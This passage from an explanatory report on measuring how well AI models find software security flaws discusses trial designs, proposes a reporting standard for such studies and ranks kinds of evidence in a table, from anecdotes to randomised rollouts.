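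The results also go out of date. When METR published its first trial in July 2025, it was about to start testing newer tools. But the repositories, the harness and the trained reviewers can be reused. Adding one more model to the paired trial of 39 repositories takes 39 more searches, or 78 with repeat runs. The test flaws need replacing as they become public, and Yang and colleagues automated most of that work.

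Reruns do not capture organisational change, but a staggered rollout does. A firm that gets a strong model may hire more reviewers or redesign how it releases fixes, and those changes could matter more than the number of flaws found in a test. None of the four designs captures the effect of publicity, because both groups read the same news.

### A reporting standard and a scale of evidence

Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures of productivity in research on AI coding assistants, while a typical study used five. Studies of bug-finding could easily end up equally hard to compare. Besides the details of model and harness discussed earlier, a trial should report:

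- the estimand and the planned analysis, with the date on which the researchers fixed them
- the list of repositories, how the researchers chose them and how they made the draw
- for each model, the number of reports that reviewers confirmed, rejected and did not check
- the number of distinct flaws that only the new model found, only the old model found, and both found
- how often reviewers correctly guessed the model
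- each model's training cutoff, and the results on flaws published after it
- computing costs, review hours and failed runs
- who paid for the trial, and whether they could have stopped its publication

The table below ranks evidence by how well it supports credit to one model.

| Evidence | Example | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Anecdote | The curl flaw credited to Mythos | The model helped to find this flaw |
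| Before-and-after count | Firefox's rise to 423 security fixes in April 2026 | Something changed around that time |
| Comparison with those who lacked access | Mosk on the Glasswing firms | The combined effect of everything that came with access, if trends were parallel |
| Rerun on known flaws | Yang and colleagues on the two GPT models | One model finds more of these flaws than another |
| Random or paired comparison on unpublished flaws, with blind review | Galea Curmi and Wilde come closest | How many more flaws one model finds in this kind of code |
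| Random rollout in which the waiting group gets the older model | None for Mythos Preview | How much one model changes an organisation's results |

The order would be different for other questions. A rerun isolates the model better than Mosk's comparison does, but it doesn't show what happened at Microsoft or Google. METR's (2026) report on its May survey of AI users notes that observational evidence is cheap to collect and covers a very wide range of tasks, but usually suffers from selection effects. Randomisation doesn't guarantee a good answer either, since METR assigned every task at random in its second trial and still does not trust the result.
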